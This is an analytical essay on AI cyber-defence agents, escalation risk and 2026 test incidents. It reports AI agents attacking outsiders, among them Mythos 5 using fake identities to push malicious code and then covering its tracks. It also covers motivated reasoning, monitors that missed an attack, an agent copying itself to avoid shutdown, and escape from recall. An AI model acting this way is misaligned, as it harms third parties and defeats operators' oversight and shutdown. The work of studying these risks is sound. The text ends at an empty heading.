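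Designers may also deliberately leave war out of the objective and instead give the agent a rule to defend and never attack. The agent's restraint then depends on how the rule defines "defence", rather than on qW. If the definition includes disabling a server from which an attack might come, the agent can strike first without breaking the rule.

Weak evidence affects the other side of the inequality by inflating p. Suppose a pattern of scanning precedes 90% of attacks but also appears in 30% of quiet weeks, and that an attack comes in one week out of a hundred. In a thousand weeks, the pattern appears before 9 attacks and in 297 quiet weeks, so when the agent sees it, the real chance of an attack is about 3%. An agent that confuses this with the 90% figure overestimates the threat thirtyfold. If qW is 6, the total expected loss from a strike is 8. At the true p, the strike averts an expected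 loss of a little over 2, so the agent should wait, but at the inflated p it seems to avert 72. The overestimate is a factual error if the agent merely reasons badly about rare events, but it is misalignment if the objective rewarded raising false alarms.

A large enough penalty for war would also protect against this mistake. In the example, a strike can avert a loss of at most 100, so with qW at 500 the agent waits however high its estimate of the probability of attack. That protection weakens as L grows, and L could be very large if the network controls nuclear forces.

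### When the operators look like a threat

The same arithmetic can lead the agent to act against people on its own side. Anything that could stop it from protecting the network adds to expected damage, including an operator who can shut it down. Suppose, using the same numbers as before, that there is a 10% chance that the operators shut the agent down and that the unguarded network would then lose 100. Hiding a copy of the agent on another server would cut the chance of losing its protection to 2%, but add a loss of 2. The agent does better by making the copy, because the expected loss falls from 10 to 4.

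The instrumental argument is that staying in operation is useful for almost any task, so an agent may protect itself even if no one gave it survival as a goal. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out a version in 2008. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) applies it to hacking. It describes an explicitly speculative worst case in which models with poorly specified goals copy out their own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or break into other systems to acquire resources. Elsewhere, the experts whose discussion the document records agreed on a more modest claim, that some kinds of training can teach a system to get around safeguards that interfere with its task.

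The argument assumes that the agent plans far enough ahead for its own shutdown to matter, understands that its operators can shut it down, and has some means of resisting, such as passwords or access to other machines. It doesn't assume that the agent is conscious or afraid. The most important assumption is that the agent's objective gives too little weight to what the operators want. If disobeying a shutdown order counted as a loss of 1,000, the agent would lose far more than it gained from the hidden copy. An agent that is unsure of its objective may also have a reason to defer. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows this in a simple mathematical model. If a person's decision to switch the agent off is good evidence that its plan was bad, the agent does better by its own objective if it leaves the switch alone. The result weakens as the agent becomes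 more certain of its goal, or as the person becomes more error-prone.

A capable agent with administrator rights meets several of these conditions, whereas a filter that blocks suspicious email meets none. Intruders often begin by using stolen administrator accounts to disable security software, so commercial security products come with "tamper protection" that makes them hard to switch off. Designers of a military agent would likewise have good reason to train it to resist being disabled. It would then have to distinguish a real order to stand down from a forged one, and obey the real one even when it calculates that doing so will harm the network. AI agents have already worked around restrictions in tests, which gives the argument some support, but these cases don't establish that an agent would act against its operators to keep defending a network.

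### What "defend forward" does to the limits

The easiest limit to enforce on an AI that defends a network is that it may take any action on that network's machines but none on machines outside it. Engineers can write that limit as a list of addresses and build it into the equipment, so the limit holds whatever the AI decides.

American doctrine has moved away from that limit. For about two decades the US military expected to succeed in cyberspace through deterrence. According to Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, this changed in 2018 with persistent engagement, under which forces must use their capabilities routinely instead of holding them in reserve. Cyber Command, which runs American military operations in cyberspace, asked for fewer operational constraints so that it could "defend forward" and chase attackers from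 network to network. Constant friction would force adversaries to spend their effort on defence, and repeated contact would teach each side what the other will tolerate. Supporters expect this to reduce tensions. Healey and Jervis, who call themselves pessimists, think that adversaries may instead treat persistent engagement as a challenge to meet.

This strategy is arguable for a human force, but for an agent it replaces a list of permitted addresses with a judgement about intent. To "disrupt hostile activity at its source", the agent must decide which activity is hostile and where its source lies, and it does so using the same estimate of p that may be biased towards alarm. The limit therefore fails when the agent overestimates the threat, which is when the limit is needed. The permitted area also has no clear boundary, because attackers work through other people's computers and almost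 any machine might count as part of a future attack.

Persistent engagement could also lead designers to give an agent a bad objective. If success is measured by how much effort the adversary has to divert to defence, an agent can score well by harassing the adversary constantly. No public document describes an agent with that objective, but it is an obvious choice for designers because prevented wars are much harder to count.

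### Why a defensive intrusion looks like preparation for attack

Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) describes a case in which breaking into foreign computers was defensive. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was trying to stop a group of Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. Its defenders asked the agency's own hackers for help. The NSA hackers first broke into the relay machines the group was using and watched it work, then traced it back and broke into five of the computers from which it launched its operations. There they found the source code of new tools and the group's future targets, which included White House officials and employees of defence contractors. Network defenders could feed that information into automated systems that block incoming attacks. In a related case, the NSA anticipated and stopped a hacking attempt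 against four senior military leaders.

To China, the same episode would have looked like American hackers deep inside Chinese machines, probably able to delete files as well as copy them. Buchanan calls this the cybersecurity dilemma, a version of the security dilemma. In that old idea from international relations, one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, and their responses leave everyone worse off. The problem is worse in cyberspace because, as Lawfare's review of the book explains, states must get into foreign networks in advance both to prepare weapons and to defend themselves well. They therefore break in whenever they can, while treating intrusions into their own networks as threats.

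States tolerate a lot of spying, and Buchanan grants that network intrusions aren't invasions. Sending soldiers onto foreign soil would be an invasion, even if their mission were defensive. States tolerate spying least around their nuclear forces. Acton (2020) warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a state might mistake espionage there for an attack on its deterrent.

An AI agent would probably aggravate the dilemma. It could enter thousands of machines where a human team enters five, and it might go from watching them to disabling them without anyone having decided that it should. Its own government may also be slow to find out. Healey and Jervis point out that, because of secrecy, very few people in any government know both the cyberattacks their country is suffering and the ones it is carrying out. If an agent attacked on its own initiative, there could be no one who knew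 both for a while. Leaders would then believe that the rival's retaliation was unprovoked, and would say so publicly.

### Legal authority and better objectives

One objection is that no AI agent would have permission to strike first. Military cyber operations need legal authority, and the most sensitive ones have required approval from very senior officials. The authority in the 2019 defence act covers responses to an ongoing campaign of attacks, which appears to exclude a first strike.

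This objection is strong if permission is also enforced technically, so that the agent can't reach foreign networks until a person supplies the means. It is weaker where commanders approve a whole class of responses in advance, because the agent then decides whether a given case belongs to that class. The statutory test is also easier to meet than it sounds. The United States accuses China and Russia of hacking it more or less continuously, so an agent could nearly always find an ongoing campaign to respond to. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but its 2023 revision exempts cyber capabilities.

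Another answer is to write a better objective and put the cost of war back in. This would fix the example, and the designers wouldn't need a precise q, since any qW above 98 rules out a strike there altogether. But an agent that counts the cost of war will also count the wars it might prevent. If the rival's attack could itself lead to war, with chance r, the inequality becomes:

(p − p′)(L + rW) > c + qW

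With q at 0.05, W at 10,000 and r at 0.5, the strike averts an expected loss of 408 but causes one of 502, so the agent waits. If r rises to 0.7, the strike averts 568, so the agent strikes. When W is very large, L and c hardly matter, and the agent compares the chance of war if it strikes with the chance if it doesn't. That is a better basis for its decision than the one it started with, but nobody knows the values of q and r, and a rival's mobilisation would raise the estimate of r at the worst time.

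A fixed ban on acting outside the network avoids this because it doesn't depend on any estimate. But it would deny defenders the kind of intelligence the NSA got from those five computers, so a military that believes in defending forward will be reluctant to accept it.

### Whether cyber attacks provoke wars

The most serious objection is that q may be very small. If cyber attacks hardly ever lead to armed conflict, an agent that ignores the possibility may be reckless but fairly harmless in practice.

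The historical record supports this. States have used cyber attacks to sabotage uranium centrifuges, cut off electricity in winter and disrupt hospitals, and Healey and Jervis accept that no victim had responded with conventional force by the time they wrote. A 2019 Cato Institute paper by Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found few aggressive attacks in data on cyber actions from 2000 to 2016, and concluded that attacks neither provoke nor deter further attacks. Leaders sometimes choose cyber operations because they are mild. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people but let a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems go ahead. Iran did not respond with violence.

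Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans how the United States should respond to an attack on its infrastructure, and varied whether it was a cyberattack, a conventional airstrike or a nuclear strike. They reported in Good Authority that when the attack killed thousands of people, 42% supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55% if it was a conventional airstrike and 62% if it was a nuclear strike. Their 2019 paper describes a "firebreak", a gap between cyber and armed conflict that escalation does not easily cross. The gap seems real, but a large minority still supported airstrikes in response to a cyberattack.

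Later work suggests the firebreak is weaker. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet read about an attack near Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight civilians. It was either a cyberattack or an armed attack, carried out by Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no named sponsor. Of the cadets who read about a cyberattack, 40.7% chose a response that counted as escalation, compared with 5.0% of those who read about an armed attack.

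Those two figures exaggerate the difference. An armed reply to a cyberattack counted as escalation, but cadets who read about an armed attack by Iran's army had no option that counted as escalation. The researchers acknowledge this and compare the answers with random choice. When the cyberattack came from insurgents sponsored by Iran, for instance, the cadets escalated 54% of the time, compared with 43% for random answers. A more useful result for judging the risk of war is that about a third of the cadets preferred to answer a cyberattack with physical force. Most of them chose milder forms of force, and cadets were less likely to choose an armed attack on a state after a cyberattack than after an armed one. Cadets don't decide on wars, and Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the result applies only loosely to a clash between nuclear powers.

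The most relevant experiment for nuclear war is a wargame reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). It put 580 players in 115 teams through crises between two nuclear states, and varied whether each side had a way into the other's nuclear command systems and a weakness in its own. Players who knew their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, which counts against the common fear that they would. Teams with a cyber weapon they trusted were riskier, because they became more willing to mount campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces.

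An agent could make the same mistake by underestimating p′, the risk that remains after a strike. Suppose it believes that its strike will cut the risk from 10% to 2%, but the rival has backups and the risk falls only to 9%. The agent expects to prevent a loss of 8 but prevents a loss of only 1, which is less than the loss from the strike itself even if no war follows. Players with vulnerable systems also tended to hand launch authority to lower levels of command or to automation, which is more of a concern for deterrence systems than for network defenders.

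### Machine speed and scale

All of this evidence concerns attacks that people planned, or hypothetical attacks that people were asked to judge. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may not apply to attacks by AI. The paper attributes the weak effects of past cyberattacks to the limited number of targets that human teams can develop and operations they can run at once. Speed, intensity and control also trade off against one another, so a fast, powerful attack tends to be hard to control. Russia's cyberattacks at the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine did limited damage, and the Ukrainians recovered quickly. An AI system that kept finding new ways in could attack again faster than the victim could repair, and keeping a power grid down for weeks does about as much harm as bombing it.

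They expect AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, since an attacker needs only one way in and has no procurement rules to follow. They recognise that defenders benefit too. In a year, the systems in DARPA's contest more than doubled the share of planted flaws they found. The two lead authors work for Dreadnode, which builds offensive AI for security testing, and Cisco, which sells network security, so both employers have an interest in governments taking the threat seriously. The argument about human limits is still plausible, but it is a forecast, and they concede that public sources contain no complete example of a strategic cyber campaign run by AI.

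Their case studies suggest another reason the peaceful record may mislead. They describe a series of cyberattacks on Iran that they attribute to Israel. In 2021 the attackers disabled about 80% of Iran's petrol stations, but they chose which stations to spare and warned the emergency services. In 2022 they caused a spill of molten steel at a mill, after checking the plant's own cameras to make sure the floor was clear. Attacks like these may have stayed below the threshold of war partly because the attackers took care to keep them there, and an agent that counts only damage to its own network has no reason to take such care.

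The scale of a cyberattack may matter more than its speed alone. A government can take days to decide how to respond to even a fast attack, unless it fears that the next one will leave it unable to respond. Hundreds of simultaneous intrusions into military networks would look much more like the start of a war than any cyberattack in the data. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) describes new paths from crisis to conventional war between the United States and China even without AI.

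The record is also too short to estimate q reliably. When something has never happened in n independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts its highest plausible chance per trial at about 3/n. Researchers have catalogued a few hundred cyber operations between rival states. Even if 300 attacks had passed without a war, the chance of war per attack could still be 1%. With W at 10,000, qW would then be 100, far above the threshold of 6. Showing that qW is below 6 would take about 5,000 attacks without a war, all similar to the one the agent is considering.

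They would probably not be similar, because q changes with circumstances. Healey and Jervis argue that cyber attacks relieve pressure in quiet times but add to it in an acute crisis, when each side may see an advantage in going first and the victim is less willing to let an attack pass. An agent that learned q in quiet times would therefore underestimate it in a crisis. Suppose the agent puts the chance of war at 1 in 1,000, so that qW is 10 and the expected harm from a strike is 12. At the usual p of 0.1, a strike averts only 8, so the agent waits for years and its operators come to trust it. Then a crisis raises p to 0.3, and a strike would avert 24. The agent still puts q at 1 in 1,000, so it attacks when the real chance of war is highest.

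## What AI agents have done beyond their instructions in cyber tasks

No armed force has published a record of how an AI agent behaves when it defends a network by itself. The nearest public evidence comes from security tests in which researchers told AI agents to break into practice networks, and some of the agents also attacked people and companies unconnected to the test. These attacks differ from a defensive agent striking first, but both failures depend on whether an agent stays within its limits when breaking them is the quickest way to reach its goal.

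### The July 2026 test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a capture-the-flag hacking exercise. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

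Agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then pressed one of them to approve the code, using fake identities it had created. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

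The behaviour started on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and stopped every run within an hour.

The test was partly to blame. In a number of runs, a configuration error led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that the challenge had no solution within its limits. AISI also didn't instruct the agent to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought that a model with alignment training would need that instruction. Yet in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended, which looks like specification gaming.

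### Whether Mythos 5 would attack a target it knew was real

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it believed they were, the attack might have resulted from a factual error, because hacking exercises are meant to involve attacking fictional targets. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, came close to testing whether the model would still have attacked if it had had accurate information.

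The AISI researchers went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its past work with a summary. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from Mythos 5's summary and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue. A simulator supplied the internet's responses, so nobody could be harmed.

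Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 statements. (Preparing an attack counted as continuing.) But when the researchers gave the model the same summaries and questioned it directly, about four of the statements were enough, on average, for it to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

An explicit prohibition stopped the model much more often than the facts alone. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. A prohibition would normally come from the user or the model's standing instructions, and might carry more weight there than in a summary.

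When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. The most common was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. Sometimes it cited the date, 2026, as evidence that its world was artificial, although it was released in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues counted 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that let the attack continue. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer invalid arguments, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

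Some of the arguments were circular. The model reasoned that the exercise must have a solution and nothing else had worked, so the maintainer must be part of it. Similarly, an agent ordered to protect a military network could argue that a strike must be within its authority because a strike is the only way left to carry out the order.

### Results for other models

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but other models behaved similarly. In replays of the incident, six of the seven models in the main comparison (all but Claude Opus 5.5) often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm a real person. This result depended somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

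The team also built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target, and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than the target.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt on an outsider | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
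| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model can score zero because it is unable to act as well as because it chooses not to. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have acted. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 7% to 32% as they became more capable, while the rate for Anthropic's models fell sharply after Mythos 5.

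Neither trend is easy to interpret, because the models could often tell that something was artificial. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might be more careful on a real network. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were in an alignment test and may have behaved well for that reason, whereas Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of its runs.

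AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues do not credit better alignment, because the models' growing awareness of tests could explain the result. In an assessment of other incidents, Anthropic attributes a decline in biased reasoning to changes in training. It has some evidence for this, since biased reasoning fell on a test not used in training when it added more alignment exercises to a model's training.

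But in one of Anthropic's own simulations, a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate was about 30%, compared with 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. With such a large gap between two simulated tests, neither rate is a reliable forecast for a real network.

### Incidents at Anthropic and how long they went unnoticed

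Anthropic built those simulations after its own Claude models broke into real third-party systems during four hacking exercises designed by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 again went furthest. It published malicious software in a public repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

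Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding task, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Having a task to finish seems to have affected how the model interpreted the evidence.

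An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company. It wrongly assumed that the attack was allowed because the company was reachable from the exercise network and had the same name as the fictional target. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In replays with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. It happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. A first search through roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A wider search through about 481 million found nothing else as severe, but only 9.2 million of those were flagged for signs of internet access, so the total is a poor basis for estimating how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance.

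Milder cases also arose in work unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

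A Korean developer forum's summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), adds that the tasks included web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. In most cases, the model could not finish the task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of this behaviour, but it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

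In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted one of the forms, a false tip about unsolved murders, to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". AISI took about three days to notice its agents' behaviour, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January break-in. A military would presumably watch its agents more closely, but even a three-day delay would be long in a crisis.

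Motivated reasoning can make detection even harder. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### Whether civilian alignment training would carry over

Armed forces now use language models that companies train largely for civilian customers, and that training discourages the models from breaking into computers. A military that wants an agent for operations in foreign networks has to undo part of that training and rely on the rest to keep the agent away from the wrong targets. The models in these tests were in a similar position, with permission to attack one target and nothing else. Anthropic considers the worst behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where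 nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but that offers little reassurance about use by a cyber command, which would give such instructions.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging evidence, from experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its score there but not in separate audits. Fictional dilemmas are very different from cyber operations, but if the result holds for military work, an agent that has learned why outsiders are off limits may behave better in a new situation than one that has practised on a list of forbidden networks.

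Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The AISI replays fit this view. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training may have worked better for direct questions about the attack than during a long, difficult task. A navy that questioned its agent about the rules of engagement might therefore get excellent answers but learn little about how the agent would behave on operations.

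Broader assessments can miss the problem too. Before Mythos 5's release, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but noted that it sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. The real difference may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its reasoning before the scenario ended. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and was also impossible to solve within the exercise's limits. A military agent could easily face conflicting evidence about whether its situation is real and a task it can't complete legitimately, and its developers would have to think of testing for both.

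In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Limited capabilities are less reassuring when a system's owners have already connected it to weapons.

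### How far the evidence applies to a military agent

No public case involves a deployed military agent. AISI stresses that its test conditions do not reflect how companies offer these models to the public, and Anthropic found that the filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three of its own incidents that it studied in depth. But developers remove such filters for some uses, including network defence. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers to invited organisations for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A military agent whose job includes entering foreign networks would also have to run without any filter that blocks this.

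Military orders would probably be clearer than these test instructions, which is a stronger reason for doubt. The prohibition stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 replays, and Opus 4.7 showed restraint when there were signs that an attack was unauthorised. Clear instructions help most when an order names its targets. They help less under a mandate to defend forward, because the agent has to judge who is hostile and motivated reasoning could distort that judgement.

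The incidents also give little evidence that an agent would resist its operators. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight in its four cases, and in some cases the model tried to stop. AISI's agents did not try to break out of their test environment or attack its systems. The evidence is more relevant to the preemption inequality, because several models gave too little weight to harming outsiders when avoiding that harm would have kept them from finishing a task.

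A model's suspicion that it is being tested is usually a problem for researchers, but it could also be a problem in war. Military agents would train largely on simulated networks, so a real crisis might look to them like another exercise. Mythos 5 and an unreleased Anthropic model both treated the real internet as a simulation despite good evidence against it. Models can also suspect a simulation outside tests. OpenAI has reported a simulation-awareness rate of 0.76% in its internal deployment traffic (cited by Järviniemi and colleagues). An agent that mistakes a nuclear-armed rival's network for part of an exercise would assume that its actions could not provoke a war.

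## How a cyber weapon could escape recall and threaten nuclear command

AISI could stop its test agents within an hour of noticing their attacks because the agents were running on its own machines. A military could not use this method to stop an agent that had copied itself onto other people's computers.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that states will build MAICAs, which are fully autonomous AIs that plan and carry out cyber operations, and may lose control of them. They think this danger is more concrete than the rogue superintelligence that usually worries AI safety researchers, because it doesn't require AI much more advanced than that of 2025.

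### Why copies are harder to stop than a vehicle

A robot tank that ignores orders eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, and soldiers know roughly where to look for it. Dubber and Lazar compare the loss of such a machine to an industrial accident. Software doesn't need resupply in the same way. An agent could put copies of itself in several countries, or spread one large model over many machines and store each piece more than once. If defenders shut down some machines, the others would keep working and replace the missing pieces elsewhere. Designers might build this in so that the weapon survives a counterattack, or the agent might discover that copies help it finish its task.

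Defenders then have to find nearly every copy. If there are 1,000 copies and defenders have an independent 99% chance of finding each one, their chance of finding them all is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. On average, ten copies survive. If the survivors double every week, there are 1,000 again in less than seven weeks, assuming they can still get into new machines. Closing the security hole they used would stop an ordinary worm (a program that spreads by itself), but a capable agent might find another.

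The comparison with fuel makes the agent's task look a little too easy, though. A large AI model needs specialised chips with a lot of memory, and most office computers and industrial controllers can't run one. Dubber and Lazar concede that a model split across distant machines would be slower and harder to hide, but they regard these as engineering problems that a rich state could solve within a few years. They also point out that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time. But a theft is over once the data has been copied, whereas the agent would have to run unnoticed in a hijacked data centre for months, using electricity that somebody else pays for.

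### Power, water and the cyber dead hand

States can coerce a rival by threatening civilian infrastructure such as electricity, fuel and water, and Dubber and Lazar expect this to shape the agents that militaries build. A runaway agent would then already have the tools to attack those services. Dubber and Lazar also expect competition to push states into fielding such agents before testing them fully.

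A "cyber dead hand" would be an agent that retaliates by itself if an attack kills its country's leaders or cuts the country off from the internet. The name comes from nuclear strategy, where the Soviet Perimeter system had a similar purpose. Dubber and Lazar think the idea would appeal most to smaller powers that can't afford a nuclear arsenal.

Such a weapon has to work without orders, so its designers can't rely on being able to recall it. They could include a coded order to stand down, but that order would have to reach every copy, and an enemy who stole the code could disarm the weapon. The agent could also attack by mistake. Its designers want it to retaliate if the state has been destroyed, but it can probably observe only that messages have stopped arriving. Messages could also stop because an undersea cable was cut, or because foreign engineers had found some of the copies and blocked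 their connections. An agent that attacked in either case would be misaligned, because its objective was badly specified.

A dead hand also deters only rivals who know about it, but a state that reveals a cyber capability helps its rivals to patch against it. Bahrami and colleagues call this the signalling paradox. A government could announce that the weapon exists and keep its methods secret, but rivals might not believe it. An agent that found new ways in as fast as defenders closed the old ones would ease this problem, but the same ability would make it harder for its owners to stop.

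### The weakest link in 2025 and now

Security specialists often divide a cyberattack into seven stages, known as the kill chain, which run from studying the target to the attacker's final action. In 2025, Dubber and Lazar argued that specialised AI tools could do each of the first six independently or nearly so. This somewhat overstated the evidence, since several of their examples were research prototypes or hackers asking a chatbot for advice. They called the last stage the weakest link. It requires an agent to decide what to do with its access and to direct the other tools towards a goal, and AI had done this mainly in controlled competitions. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a complete MAICA.

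AI agents have since become much better at this stage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 made such choices itself, for example when it moved from a public software repository into a security company's database.

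Deciding what to do next is therefore no longer the obvious obstacle, at least in short operations against weakly defended targets. Surviving on stolen hardware is now probably harder. In a 2024 experiment that Dubber and Lazar cite, two open models got working copies of themselves running in many of their trials, but on a computer the researchers had given them. There is no publicly known case of a capable agent running a long campaign while hiding from both its victims and its makers.

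### NotPetya

State malware has already spread far past its target without any AI. On 27 June 2017, a program called NotPetya began disabling computers around the world. The White House described it as part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this and other attacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*.

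The attackers got in through an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used for their taxes. From there NotPetya spread by itself using two tools, according to InsideHook. One was an American hacking tool that had leaked from the NSA and worked on computers without a recent security update. The other extracted passwords from a computer's memory and used them to get into other computers on the same network, including some that had the update. NotPetya reached other countries through the internal networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the data.

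In Pennsylvania, NotPetya disabled the Heritage Valley health system's computers for surgery, cardiology and radiology for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, and cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. ESET's figure probably reflects the number of infections more than the financial losses, because multinationals had the largest published losses.

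Estimates of NotPetya's worldwide cost run as high as $10 billion, according to CyberScoop. That figure comes from a White House assessment reported by Wired and is hard to check. The Irregular Warfare Initiative could find only $4.9 billion in publicly reported losses. Firms that NotPetya never infected also lost money. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that disruption passed from the victims to their customers and amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more, which suggests that attacks on water and electricity would be especially damaging, since most customers there have only one supplier.

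NotPetya behaved as it was programmed to, so it was not misaligned. Its creators either misjudged how far it would spread or didn't much care, and they had no way to shut it off remotely. WannaCry, another worm from the same year, had something like an off switch. It checked a web address before spreading, and when a security researcher registered that address, most new infections stopped. An off switch might not have helped with NotPetya, because it did most of its damage within hours.

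A more intelligent weapon might have done less harm abroad. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) points out that AI could choose its targets more precisely than a worm does, which might reduce accidental infections. An agent that could tell a Ukrainian ministry from a Danish shipping company could have spared the company. Whether it would have done so depends on how much weight its objective gave to avoiding harm to outsiders.

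### How a stray intrusion could look like a disarming strike

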